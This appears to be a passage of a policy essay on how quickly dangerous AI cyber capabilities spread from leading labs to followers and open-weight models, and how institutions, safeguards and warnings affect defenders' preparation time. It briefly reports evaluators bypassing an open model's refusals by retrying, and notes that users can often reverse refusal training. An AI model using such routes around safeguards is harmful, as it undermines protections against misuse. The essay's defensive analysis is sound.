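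Suppose three developers have 100, 10 and 1 units of compute, and a dangerous capability requires 100 units. The largest developer gets it immediately. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the second gets it after 25 months and the third after 50. When the second developer reaches the capability, the largest can train a model with ten times the compute then required.

If this pattern holds, the companies with the most compute will usually discover a danger first, and governments can concentrate their testing on those companies. Defenders can then use stronger models than attackers have. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the cyber capability of frontier models would grow 2.6-fold during a lag of six and a half months.

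A stronger model is most useful for tasks it can complete alone, such as checking code. It can't get a hospital to replace an old computer or a volunteer to work at the weekend. Toner thinks that frontier models can sometimes help defend against older ones, but treats this as only one part of adaptation.

Dangers can also appear first in models that have already spread. Someone may find a better way to use an existing open-weight model, which would suddenly make every downloaded copy more capable. In that case L is zero, and defenders have no warning.

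A leader must also notice what its model can do. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security start-up AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models were as useful to an attacker as Mythos Preview. But it suggests that part of the ability to find flaws had spread before most people started to worry about it. If so, N was longer than L, and the warning came after the capability was widely available.

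### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

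Glasswing supports their emphasis. Finding flaws became much faster, so checking reports, writing patches and installing them became the slow steps. A better model alone would mostly have lengthened the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. Paying maintainers, or giving them tools that propose tested patches, would shorten R directly.

Kapoor and colleagues see bottlenecks as the starting point for reform. When drug trials are slow, they say, the right response is to ask whether trials can be made faster, not just to conclude that AI will have little effect on medicine. They also accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

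Slow institutions don't protect against every danger, though. A company may need years to reorganise its work around AI, which delays both benefits and disruption. A small criminal group can download a model on the day it appears and use it without going through procurement. If the defenders are large organisations and the attackers are not, slow institutional change lengthens R more than it lengthens L. This strengthens the argument for resilience and makes the expectation of a gradual transition less reassuring.

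### Do safety methods spread as fast?

A short lag would be less worrying if followers copied safeguards as quickly as capabilities, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do. The lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no safety equivalent, and the GitHub study of safety benchmarks recorded how much attention the benchmarks received, not whether developers used them to make models safer.

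The available cases are mixed. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow human wishes, and it became standard because it also made chatbots more useful. OpenAI, like Anthropic, reserves its strongest cyber abilities for vetted users. Moonshot tried to weaken its model's hacking skills, which suggests that some followers also take the problem seriously.

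But AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved figuring out how a program works without access to its source code. AISI got around the refusals by retrying a few times.

Some safeguards can't spread to open-weight models, because a company can monitor users, block requests and ban accounts only while it runs the model itself. Training a model to refuse harmful requests carries over to a downloaded copy, but users can often reverse it easily.

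Commercial incentives probably slow the spread of other safety methods. A follower gets higher scores and more customers by copying a better training method, but may annoy legitimate users by copying a strict filter. Safety methods therefore likely spread fastest when they also improve the product or when governments require them, but this is a guess from a handful of examples.

### Warning from models nobody can use

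The public's warning time starts when the public learns of a capability, not when a laboratory first has it. If followers can start only once they see the leader's model, secrecy doesn't shorten the warning time, because it delays followers as much as it delays the public.

If rivals are working independently of the leader, secrecy shortens the warning time. If a rival is six and a half months behind and the leader keeps its model internal for six months, the public gets about two weeks of warning before the rival's release. If the leader never announces the capability, the rival's release is the first public sign of it, so the public gets no warning.

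Anthropic must have had some of Mythos Preview's abilities before April. Epoch AI mentions test results for an earlier internal version that was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5.

Companies can warn of new capabilities without releasing a model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger rating in its safety framework. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Bilge (2026) adds that OpenAI had reportedly just dismantled the team responsible for such ratings. If so, outsiders may find it harder to judge future announcements, or the lack of them.

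A public warning can also help rivals, because they learn from it that the capability is possible and worth pursuing. If an announcement lets defenders start three months sooner but also brings a rival's model forward by four months, defenders have one month less to prepare. Companies can avoid some of this problem by first telling governments and the maintainers of critical software, who can begin work while the capability is still secret, though everyone else will have to wait for the patches.
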